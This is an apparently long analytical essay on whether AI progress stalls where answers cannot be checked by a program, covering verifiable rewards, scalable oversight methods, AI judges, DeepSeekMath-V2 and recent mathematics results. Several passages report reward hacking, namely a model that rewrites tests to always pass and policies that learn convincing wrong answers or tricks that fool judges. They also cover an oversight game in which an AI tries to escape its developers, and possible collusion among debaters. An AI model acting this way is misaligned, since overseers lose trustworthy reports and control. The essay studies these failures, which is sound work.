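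The two readings may also be closer than they look. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple sub-tasks lets a model build complex solutions that the base model never produced. If a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete all 20 about once in a million tries. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 12% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that it had almost no chance of solving before.

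### Gains from meaningless rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen models with "spurious" rewards, including random ones, and the models' mathematics scores still rose a great deal. Models from other families gained much less. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model.

Other researchers suspected contamination. If the Qwen models had seen the test problems in pretraining, almost any further training on mathematics might have helped them recall the answers. On freshly generated problems, which the models couldn't have memorized, only accurate rewards gave reliable gains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, lists contamination among the obstacles to settling it. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may also gain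 from poor rewards by learning to present answers in the form the checker expects.

Both explanations weaken the evidence on each side. Yue and colleagues and several of their critics relied mainly on Qwen models, so memorized answers could have inflated both the base models' results when given many tries and the apparent gains from training.

### What each reading implies for a ceiling

If the training only draws out ability the base model already has, the base model limits how good the trained model can get. There may still be a lot of room for improvement within that limit. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and all of them left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's score with one try and the base model's score with 256. Even a perfect checker couldn't take a model past the limit, though better pretraining would raise it. A shortage of checkers would also matter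 less, since a few problems might be enough to draw out most of the model's ability.

If the training adds ability, how far models can improve depends on the supply of checkable problems that they find hard but have some chance of solving. Models could then get far ahead of people in mathematics and programming. The argument for a slowdown would be stronger in every other field, because nothing there would build ability in the same way.

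In these experiments, training mostly drew out ability the models already had. It added a little new ability, and more when it ran longer or focused on the right problems. But the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and AI companies have since used much more computing power for reinforcement learning on much larger models. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually enable a model to surpass its base model.

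### Where the checks come from

A program that checks answers applies rules that people chose in advance, and some of those rules are bad. Even the rule for where the answer must appear can affect scores. When Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any of the boxes a model had drawn around its results, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. A stricter checker would have marked those answers wrong. If training then taught the model where to put its answer, the higher score would have looked like an improvement in mathematics.

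Software tests leave more room for error. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real programming problems, in February 2026. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. An excellent programmer could therefore score as low as 84% on the full set. If models' scores level off near there, the effect of flawed tests could be mistaken for a slowdown in AI progress. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the published solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones. When developers use tests like these as a reward, training pushes the model towards whatever the test's author expected.

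Work can also pass tests that it should fail. Byrnes mentions a model that gets its reward by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. People then have to decide whether to count such results, and their decision can change the measured rate of progress. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

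## AI judges for work that no program can check

Programs can't score a legal opinion, a product plan or a proof written in ordinary prose. To train AI on such work, developers need another judge, and unaided people soon reach the limits that the slowdown argument relies on. Scalable oversight methods extend human judgment, usually with help from AI. Researchers proposed them mainly to keep AI systems under control, but a judge who can assess harder work can also reward it, so they might also keep capability growing.

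### Three proposals from 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI agents argue in front of a human judge. Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The person leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has no reply that would change the person's mind, and training rewards the winner. The person only has to judge the point where the argument ends, without comparing every destination or thinking of the passport problem themselves.

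The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with prime numbers. Suppose an agent states how many primes there are below $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The agent then splits that half in the same way, and after 40 splits only one number is left. The judge can catch an error in a count of billions by doing some addition and checking whether one number is prime.

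In logical notation, let $H(q, x)$ mean that the judge approves answer $x$ to question $q$. Ordinary training by reward looks for an answer the judge approves, and a debate with one reply looks for an answer that survives every objection $y$:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

With perfect debaters and enough rounds, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect. In their only experiment, two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing pixels to a simple classifier to make their case. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

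An honest debater also has to find the flaw in a false argument, which may take much more work than creating it. *AI safety via debate* assumed that the honest side could carry out an exponentially long computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules that let the honest side use only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. In earlier experiments with human debaters, the debater with the wrong answer built a long, complicated argument, and the debater with the right answer couldn't find a short rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. An argument about economic policy may have no single step that is easy to show false, unlike a wrong count of primes, which has a wrong half every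 time it is split.

Amplification divides a hard judgment into easier ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses as its main example a person choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, whose real results will take ten years to arrive. The person asks several copies of the current model narrower questions, such as what each design would cost to build, how often it would break down and which groups it would serve badly, then weighs the answers and picks a design. Developers train the model to make that choice directly, and the person uses copies of the improved model for the next question. The person and the copies together have to do only slightly better than a single copy, because each round starts from a better model.

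Christiano and colleagues tested this on five puzzles with known answers. One asked where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its place after 32 repetitions, one can ask where 16 lead, then ask where another 16 lead from there. Models trained this way learned almost as fast as models trained on the right answers, and needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question rather than tens of millions of right answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems such as the transit choice.

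Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which developers train assistants to help people rate the next model's work. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading each novel to rate it would take a person far too long, so developers first train assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People can judge these reports and use them to rate the novels. If no assistant reports on some aspect of a novel, such as its originality, the writing model can neglect that aspect without losing reward. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the models trained with their help.

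### Tests with people and models as judges

Most early tests of debate used questions about short stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) note that earlier debates of one or two turns hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy. Debate did help in their own experiment, which used human debaters, hid the story from the judges, and let the judges ask questions and decide when to stop.

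In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, which is the opposite of what the slowdown argument would predict. However, these judges lacked information rather than skill. They hadn't read the story being debated but could have understood it, so a debater could help them by quoting the right passage. A quotation won't help as much when a judge can't follow a proof. A later study by Kenton and colleagues found only limited benefits on a wider range of reasoning tasks, according to *Scalable Oversight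 for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025).

Leike suggested a simpler kind of help, a model that points out mistakes for a person to confirm. OpenAI's 2024 paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reported that models trained to criticize code help catch bugs in code written by language models. Wen and colleagues extended this idea by asking whether judging a criticism is easier than writing one, and whether judging a criticism of a criticism is easier still.

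The first test had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. On the mathematics questions, people working alone were right 66% of the time. Those who saw two earlier answers were right 83% of the time, those who also saw two criticisms 91%, and those who saw a further layer of criticism 94%. Much of this gain comes from the extra work, since a simple majority vote among answers that took about as much total effort as the last stage was right 86% of the time.

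Wen and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers and criticisms with ones from AI models, on questions where the models did better than the participants:

| Questions and model | People alone | AI's answers | People shown two AI answers | Also shown AI criticisms | Also shown criticisms of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
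| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In every row, people who compared two AI answers did better than the AI that wrote them, even though people working alone did worse than the AI. A weaker judge can therefore give a stronger model useful feedback. Adding criticisms helped in three of the four cases, but adding criticisms of those criticisms made results worse in three. The differences between the later columns are small, and the pattern gives little reason to expect that adding more layers would let people judge increasingly hard work. Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always got wrong, the ones where help would matter most.

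Models did worse when they had to do all the criticism themselves. Across several models and benchmarks, their criticisms mostly failed to improve their first answers. On questions that the models usually got wrong, two models chose between a right and a wrong answer with 42% and 56% accuracy. When both answers were wrong, one model found the right answer 14% of the time and the other 1%. These were small models without special training as critics. But their low scores when both answers were wrong show a problem for any judge that relies on the policy's own attempts, because all of those attempts may be wrong when a question is at the limit of the policy's ability.

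In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees widens. They had language models play four games between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. In debate, the guard is the judge. In the others, it tries to spot malicious code, find the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, or stop a simulated AI from escaping its developers. The researchers rated the models' general ability by their Chatbot Arena scores and fitted lines to show how skill in each role rose with that ability.

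They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one that becomes the next overseer. A smaller step is more likely to succeed, but every step in the chain has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 85% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 52% of the time. The strength gap is measured on the scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of games. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape. All four rates fall when the final system is stronger.

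In the individual debates, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters on three of the four sets of questions. Being more persuasive may not have helped them win because each debater faced an opponent that could expose its tricks. This result is more encouraging than that of the study of AI canvassers, which had no opponent. But it assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. In the code game, extra ability helped the attackers more than the guards, mainly because stronger models more often wrote malicious code that worked, not because they hid it better.

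### Rubrics, self-judgment and agreement as rewards

In 2025 and 2026, developers were using AI judgments as training rewards, often without anyone looking at the individual answers. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to produce such rewards.

One method is to write a list of criteria, or rubric, and have a language model score each answer against it. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give one point each for asking how long the pain has lasted, asking about medication, naming the signs of an emergency and avoiding a firm diagnosis. An answer that meets three of the four criteria scores 0.75. The model checks four specific things instead of rating the answer as a whole. People can write the criteria, or a model can derive them from an expert's answer. In Baichuan-M2, a medical system, one model plays the patient while another part of the system writes criteria suited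 to the conversation.

Rubrics apply expert knowledge to many answers, but an answer that meets every criterion may still contain a dangerous mistake that whoever wrote the rubric didn't think of. AI judges also have biases that the model being trained can exploit. Yang and colleagues list preferences for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for the judge's own writing. A panel of different judges reduces some of these biases.

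Another approach is to let one model both write and judge. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model writes several answers, scores them, and trains on pairs made of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In a later version, the model also judges its own judgments. This approach can help if the model recognizes good work more reliably than it produces it. Self-criticism worked poorly in Wen and colleagues' tests, which suggests that models often don't do so without special training.

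For questions with short answers, developers can reward agreement. The model answers a question many times, and each answer $y_i$ gets the reward

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ is the most common answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Some methods reward a model for giving its own most common answer. If 5 of 8 attempts give 42, those five get the reward, whether or not 42 is right. Other methods reward the model for assigning a high probability to its own words. Yang and colleagues explain that rewarding confidence works only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and tends to be more confident when it is right. They interpret the reported gains in mathematics and code as bringing out abilities the model already had. Such rewards could help a developer get more out of a base model, but they help little with problems where the model's most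 common answer is wrong.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its trained proof grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most fully documented attempts to train a judge alongside a policy. DeepSeek's earlier models were rewarded for correct final answers, which a model can reach by bad reasoning. These models often wrote invalid proofs and then accepted them as correct. They had no useful generation–verification gap, so DeepSeek had to create one.

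1. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that called for proofs and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0.
2. DeepSeek trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then grade it. The reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the verifier's grade and $s$ the expert's.
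3. This reward had a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the reasons. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and DeepSeek used their grades to train a second checker, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the criticisms were real and justified the grade. From then on, the verifier's reward also depended on this checker's score.
4. The verifier's grades became the reward for a prover, trained with the same group-based algorithm as R1.
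5. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on new proofs that were hard to grade, used the confirmed criticisms to label them, and trained the next verifier on these labels.

The second check raised the average quality score of the verifier's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the verifier's grades stayed just as accurate. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are weaker evidence than expert grades would be.

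At first, the prover tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. DeepSeek therefore had it write a criticism and a grade after each proof, and rewarded both parts:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own grade, and $m$ is the quality of the prover's criticism. (The output also has to follow the required format.) With $m = 1$ throughout, the rewards are:

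| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and a higher reward still for fixing it. It therefore benefits from looking for flaws and fixing them before it finishes.

The fifth step was meant to keep the verifier able to grade the proofs as they improved. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent criticisms, and the meta-verifier checked each reported problem several times. If enough of the criticisms that gave the lowest grade held up, the proof got that grade. If no criticism held up, it got a 1. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that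 the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

Extra computation helps here because a verifier that usually misses an error may still catch it if it reads the work many times. In a hypothetical case where each reading has an independent 20% chance of catching a given flaw, the verifier would miss it 80% of the time with one reading, 17% of the time with 8, and less than once in a million times with 64. If the verifier can't work out why a step is wrong, it may miss the flaw on every reading, and then more computation makes no difference.

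With heavy computation, the finished model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For each problem it started with 64 proofs, criticized each 64 times, and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on DeepSeek's own verifier. The model did less well on the hardest olympiad problems, but it usually identified the real gaps in the proofs it couldn't complete.

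This is good evidence that a trained AI judge can reward work that no program can check and take over most of the grading. It is weaker evidence about work that people can't judge, because experts can grade olympiad proofs and wrote the standard that the verifier learned. Without experts who could grade the proofs, DeepSeek could not have confirmed that the automatic labels were still right.

### Why judging is hardest at the frontier

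Rewards are less reliable when right answers are rare, even if the judge is equally good on every question. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a share $q$ of the attempts are right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)}$$

The last column of this table requires three such judges to agree, and assumes that they make their mistakes independently:

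| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, one judge | Accepted answers that are right, three judges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 15% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 85% |

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, about 95% of the rewarded answers are right when half the attempts succeed. When one in a hundred succeeds, 1,000 attempts contain 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. The judge accepts 9 of the right ones and about 50 of the wrong ones, so only 15% of the rewarded answers are right. To keep that figure at 95%, the judge could accept only about one wrong answer in 2,000. A judge's mistakes therefore matter most on problems that the policy rarely solves, and new abilities have to come from those problems.

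As with human raters, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. Suppose the 50 wrong answers all use the same trick, such as writing "it is easy to see" in place of the hardest step, and the judge always accepts it. The trick is then rewarded every time, while a correct proof is rewarded only 90% of the time. With enough training, a policy would maximize its reward by using the trick on every problem, even those it used to solve.

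Yang and colleagues review studies that support this. Training can tolerate a fair amount of random error in the checks, and checks that consistently reject some right answers mostly delay learning. But if the checks consistently accept a recognizable kind of wrong answer, training can plateau or collapse.

Adding judges works well in the table only because their mistakes are independent. The same trick may fool three copies of one model, or three models trained on similar text. The last column would then look much like the one before it.

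### Shared errors, collapse and drift

Some judges fail in ways that no person would. Yang and colleagues mention language-model judges that rewarded answers consisting only of punctuation, or of generic opening phrases with no solution after them. These are cases of overoptimization, and developers can fix them once they notice. Failures that look like good work are harder to notice. In one experiment, a policy trained against a judge without access to the right answers learned to write more convincing wrong answers without becoming more accurate. These answers also fooled judges from other model families, so a developer who used another company's model as an independent check might have missed the problem.

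Training on agreement tends to improve results at first and then make them worse. Rewarding the most common answer makes it even more common, and correct minority answers disappear. After long training, the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, and some models end up giving the same answer to everything. Rewarding confidence causes a similar decline, since a model can become more confident without becoming more correct. Changing the training settings can delay the decline, but it doesn't provide evidence about which answers are right.

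A judge can also drift when it learns from its own verdicts. In SPELL, a verifier trained only on its own majority votes could become more lenient until it marked every answer correct, which would leave the model being trained with nothing to learn from. SPELL limits this drift by testing the verifier on questions whose answers a program can check. This works as long as checkable questions reveal the same errors as uncheckable ones, but a verifier might stay accurate in arithmetic while becoming too lenient about legal arguments.

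### Which human inputs remain

Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels, according to what people still have to provide while the model learns:

| Level | Where rewards come from | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | a human answer or judgment for each task | every answer or judgment, and the tasks |
| L1 | a reusable judge based on human standards | examples, grades or criteria for the judge, and the tasks |
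| L2 | the model's confidence or agreement, stored references, or results in an environment | mostly the tasks and environments |
| L3 | the same kinds of sources, on tasks or environments that change as the model learns | broad goals, limits and starting conditions |
| L4 | judges that develop together with the model and its tasks | the overall intent, safety limits and independent oversight |

Training from human feedback uses both L0 and L1, because people compare individual answers and a reward model then reuses their preferences. DeepSeekMath-V2 belongs at L1 because its verifier continued to apply the experts' standards after they stopped grading new proofs. Yang and colleagues include L4 as an ideal to mark the end of the scale.

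A higher level means less human work, but not necessarily better judgment. A model that trains on its own majority vote is at L2, one level above DeepSeek's verifier, but its reward includes no outside evidence about whether a proof is valid. Running a program to check the work is also at L2 and gives much stronger evidence. Predicting a slowdown therefore requires knowing what evidence the reward is based on, as well as how many people are still involved.

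At L1 and above, a fixed judge will eventually fall behind an improving policy. Wen and colleagues argue that reward models have to improve alongside the policy, and DeepSeek designed its training to do this. Each new verifier after the first started from a model that had learned both to prove and to verify, so improvements in one skill could help the other. In Engels and colleagues' debates, a model's skill as a judge rose with its general ability. In their code game, however, the attackers gained more from extra ability than the guards did, which suggests that judges won't always keep up with the models they judge.

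Leike's flat line for what people can evaluate starts to rise when AI helps them, and whether the policy catches up with the judges depends on how fast it rises. Suppose the judges can at first reliably assess work 20 points harder than the policy can produce, on some scale of difficulty, and each generation of the policy gains 10 points. If the judges gain nothing, the policy catches up after two generations. If they gain 8 points per generation, it catches up after ten, and if they gain 10 or more, it never catches up.

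## Whether progress has slowed where people cannot check the work

The two sides of the dispute make different predictions about the AI systems released since 2024. If the slowdown argument is right, progress should level off as the systems reach the level of the experts who judge them, and the systems should keep improving faster on work that a program can check than on work that it can't. If the momentum argument is right, neither effect should last long.

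If AI lags at work people can't check, that alone doesn't show whether its progress there has slowed. Suppose ability at checkable work rises by 14 points a year on some scale. If ability at uncheckable work rises just as fast but runs a year behind, the gap stays at 14 points. If it rises by only 6 points a year, the gap grows from 14 points to 22 after one year and 38 after three. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the same kind of work at two or more dates.

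### The overall trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

| Best model so far | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
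| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch later put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. The best score rose by about 15 points a year in the 11 months before GPT-5 and about 16 points a year in the 13 months after it, which doesn't suggest a plateau. But the index doesn't show where human experts would score, and its estimates are too rough to reveal a slowdown of a few months. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159 to 166.

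Progress on the index sped up as models got better. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. People who expect a slowdown can accept this, because reasoning models learn largely from rewards that programs compute. In their view, progress sped up where developers no longer needed human judges, so the speedup is little evidence about progress on work that people still have to judge.

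Comparing two DeepSeek models gives a rough idea of how much the new training raised scores. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and R1, which the company built on the same base model and released a month later, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is about what the best non-reasoning models gained in a year.

Those non-reasoning models, whose later training relied more on human ratings, didn't stall either. Their best score rose from 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 138 in February 2025 (GPT-4.5). But developers also spent more on pretraining over those two years, so the rise doesn't show that the ratings were still helping.

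The index is also weighted toward checkable work, as benchmarks generally are, so it could keep rising even if progress on other work had stopped. If models gained 15 points a year on checkable tasks that made up nine-tenths of an index, and nothing on the rest, the index would still rise by 13.5 points a year, close to what Epoch observes.

Evidence from inside the companies is harder to assess. METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic's research in November 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

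### Mathematics, from test questions to open problems

FrontierMath, another Epoch project, is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra in the model's September 2026 launch announcement.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch found many mistakes in the first. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch's summary of the audit, which covered all four tiers. Scores rose after the corrections, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version, a false ceiling like the one in SWE-bench Verified. The corrected test now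 has the opposite problem, because a model that solves nearly everything has no room left to show progress.

FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so a program only needs to compare the final result. Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians called First Proof set a test closer to research, asking for proofs of ten problems that its members had solved but not yet published. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them. OpenAI put forward six proofs from newer in-house models that had worked for a week alongside human experts, and mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one.

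By the autumn OpenAI was publishing proofs for unsolved problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, covering 372 groups of related results. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question in operator algebras open since the 1940s. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

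OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, and the success rate is hard to interpret. If each group of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), a press report from late November. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with many of the problems itself, because they are so specific. If it did, it may have chosen problems it could solve.

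### What the proof checker leaves to readers

Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in the formal language Lean. If that means 42% of the 372 groups, about 216 have no such proof. If an expert needed a month to check each of these, checking them all would take one person 18 years. OpenAI says the average result used computing power equivalent to three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot. At that average, 216 results would take the equivalent of 27 days.

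Checking proofs carefully is slow even when the graders are paid. First Proof hired experts to grade its second round, and they met at Harvard for two days of intensive review. Scientific American reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, and quotes Williams, a member of the team, calling the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

Readers found mistakes in OpenAI's release almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. The true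 share with mistakes is probably higher, since few people could have read many of the papers closely in that time. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Lean would normally catch a sign error, because the next step wouldn't follow. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. For example, if a theorem is about all networks of a certain kind, but the formal definition accidentally describes networks that can't exist, Lean will accept a proof that every such network has any given property, because there can be no counterexample.

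Verifying a Lean proof may also do little to verify the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model spent about 88 hours on the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the result probably stands, but mathematicians have less reason to trust the published explanation of it. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

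On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about how little space a rotating needle needs, and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast certain computations can be. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically well defined. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Genewein and colleagues list "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis from both OpenAI and Claude. Agreement between two AI systems is some evidence that the hypothesis is false, but it is weaker evidence if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

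So far, mathematics counts against a plateau near expert level. Within a year, models went from failing most of Epoch's hardest test questions to producing proofs of open problems, and a machine has checked at least some of those proofs. The unformalized proofs will be a better test of the slowdown argument. If most turn out to be right, the model can also do good work where no program checks the result. Even so, reviewers so far mainly lack time, though in some cases they may also lack the ability to follow the work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favorite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

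### Professional work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what still prevents AI from doing most intellectual work, and also reviewed the literature and held a workshop. It mostly chose experts who think that scaling up language models will be enough. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* nevertheless concludes that performance "is lagging" outside fields where success is easy to check. It points to work whose results come slowly and are hard to trace back to a decision, and to work that calls for aesthetic or intuitive judgment, which is hard to rate objectively.

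This evidence shows a gap at one date, and newer models have made part of it out of date. Most of the experts AISI interviewed said that AI systems had failed to produce original scientific insights. If OpenAI's manuscripts hold up, that is no longer true in mathematics. Mathematics is also the field with the best machine checks, which suggests that being able to check the work helps progress.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports more recent tests, in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two models that score highest on its index. The highest benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee good enough work at a small research organization, which is fairly direct evidence against reading the index as a measure of general usefulness.

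Developers report steady gains on tests of professional work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. These are the company's own results, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026):

| Test | Work | GPT-6.2 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
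| Agents' Last Exam | 122 assignments with several steps, scored with partial credit | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra |
| GDPval v2 | projects from consulting, finance and design | 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra |
| Harvey LAB-AA | legal assignments based on several documents | more than twice Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate |
| AA-AnalystAgent | questions about real spreadsheets and reports | 62.5% of questions right on all five attempts |

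The gains don't suggest a plateau. But to build tests like these, people have to make the work checkable. Each legal assignment comes with a detailed brief, and a submission has to meet every requirement in it. A submission with an invented citation or another serious factual error gets zero. A reviewer can verify these things without deciding whether the advice was wise. The hardest professional judgments, such as whether a client should settle a lawsuit, are the least likely to appear in a benchmark, so models could be making slow progress on them without any published score showing it.

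A business is also easier to launch than to assess. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before the projects go out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. This is far more ambitious than running a vending machine, which an earlier Claude model did without making a profit. AISI cites that case as an example of AI struggling in realistic settings. It will take about a year to find out whether the new business idea was any good.

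Mollick still sees important areas where the model falls well short of people. He says its shortcomings are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. Developers can't easily write a reward that penalizes a fault users struggle to describe.

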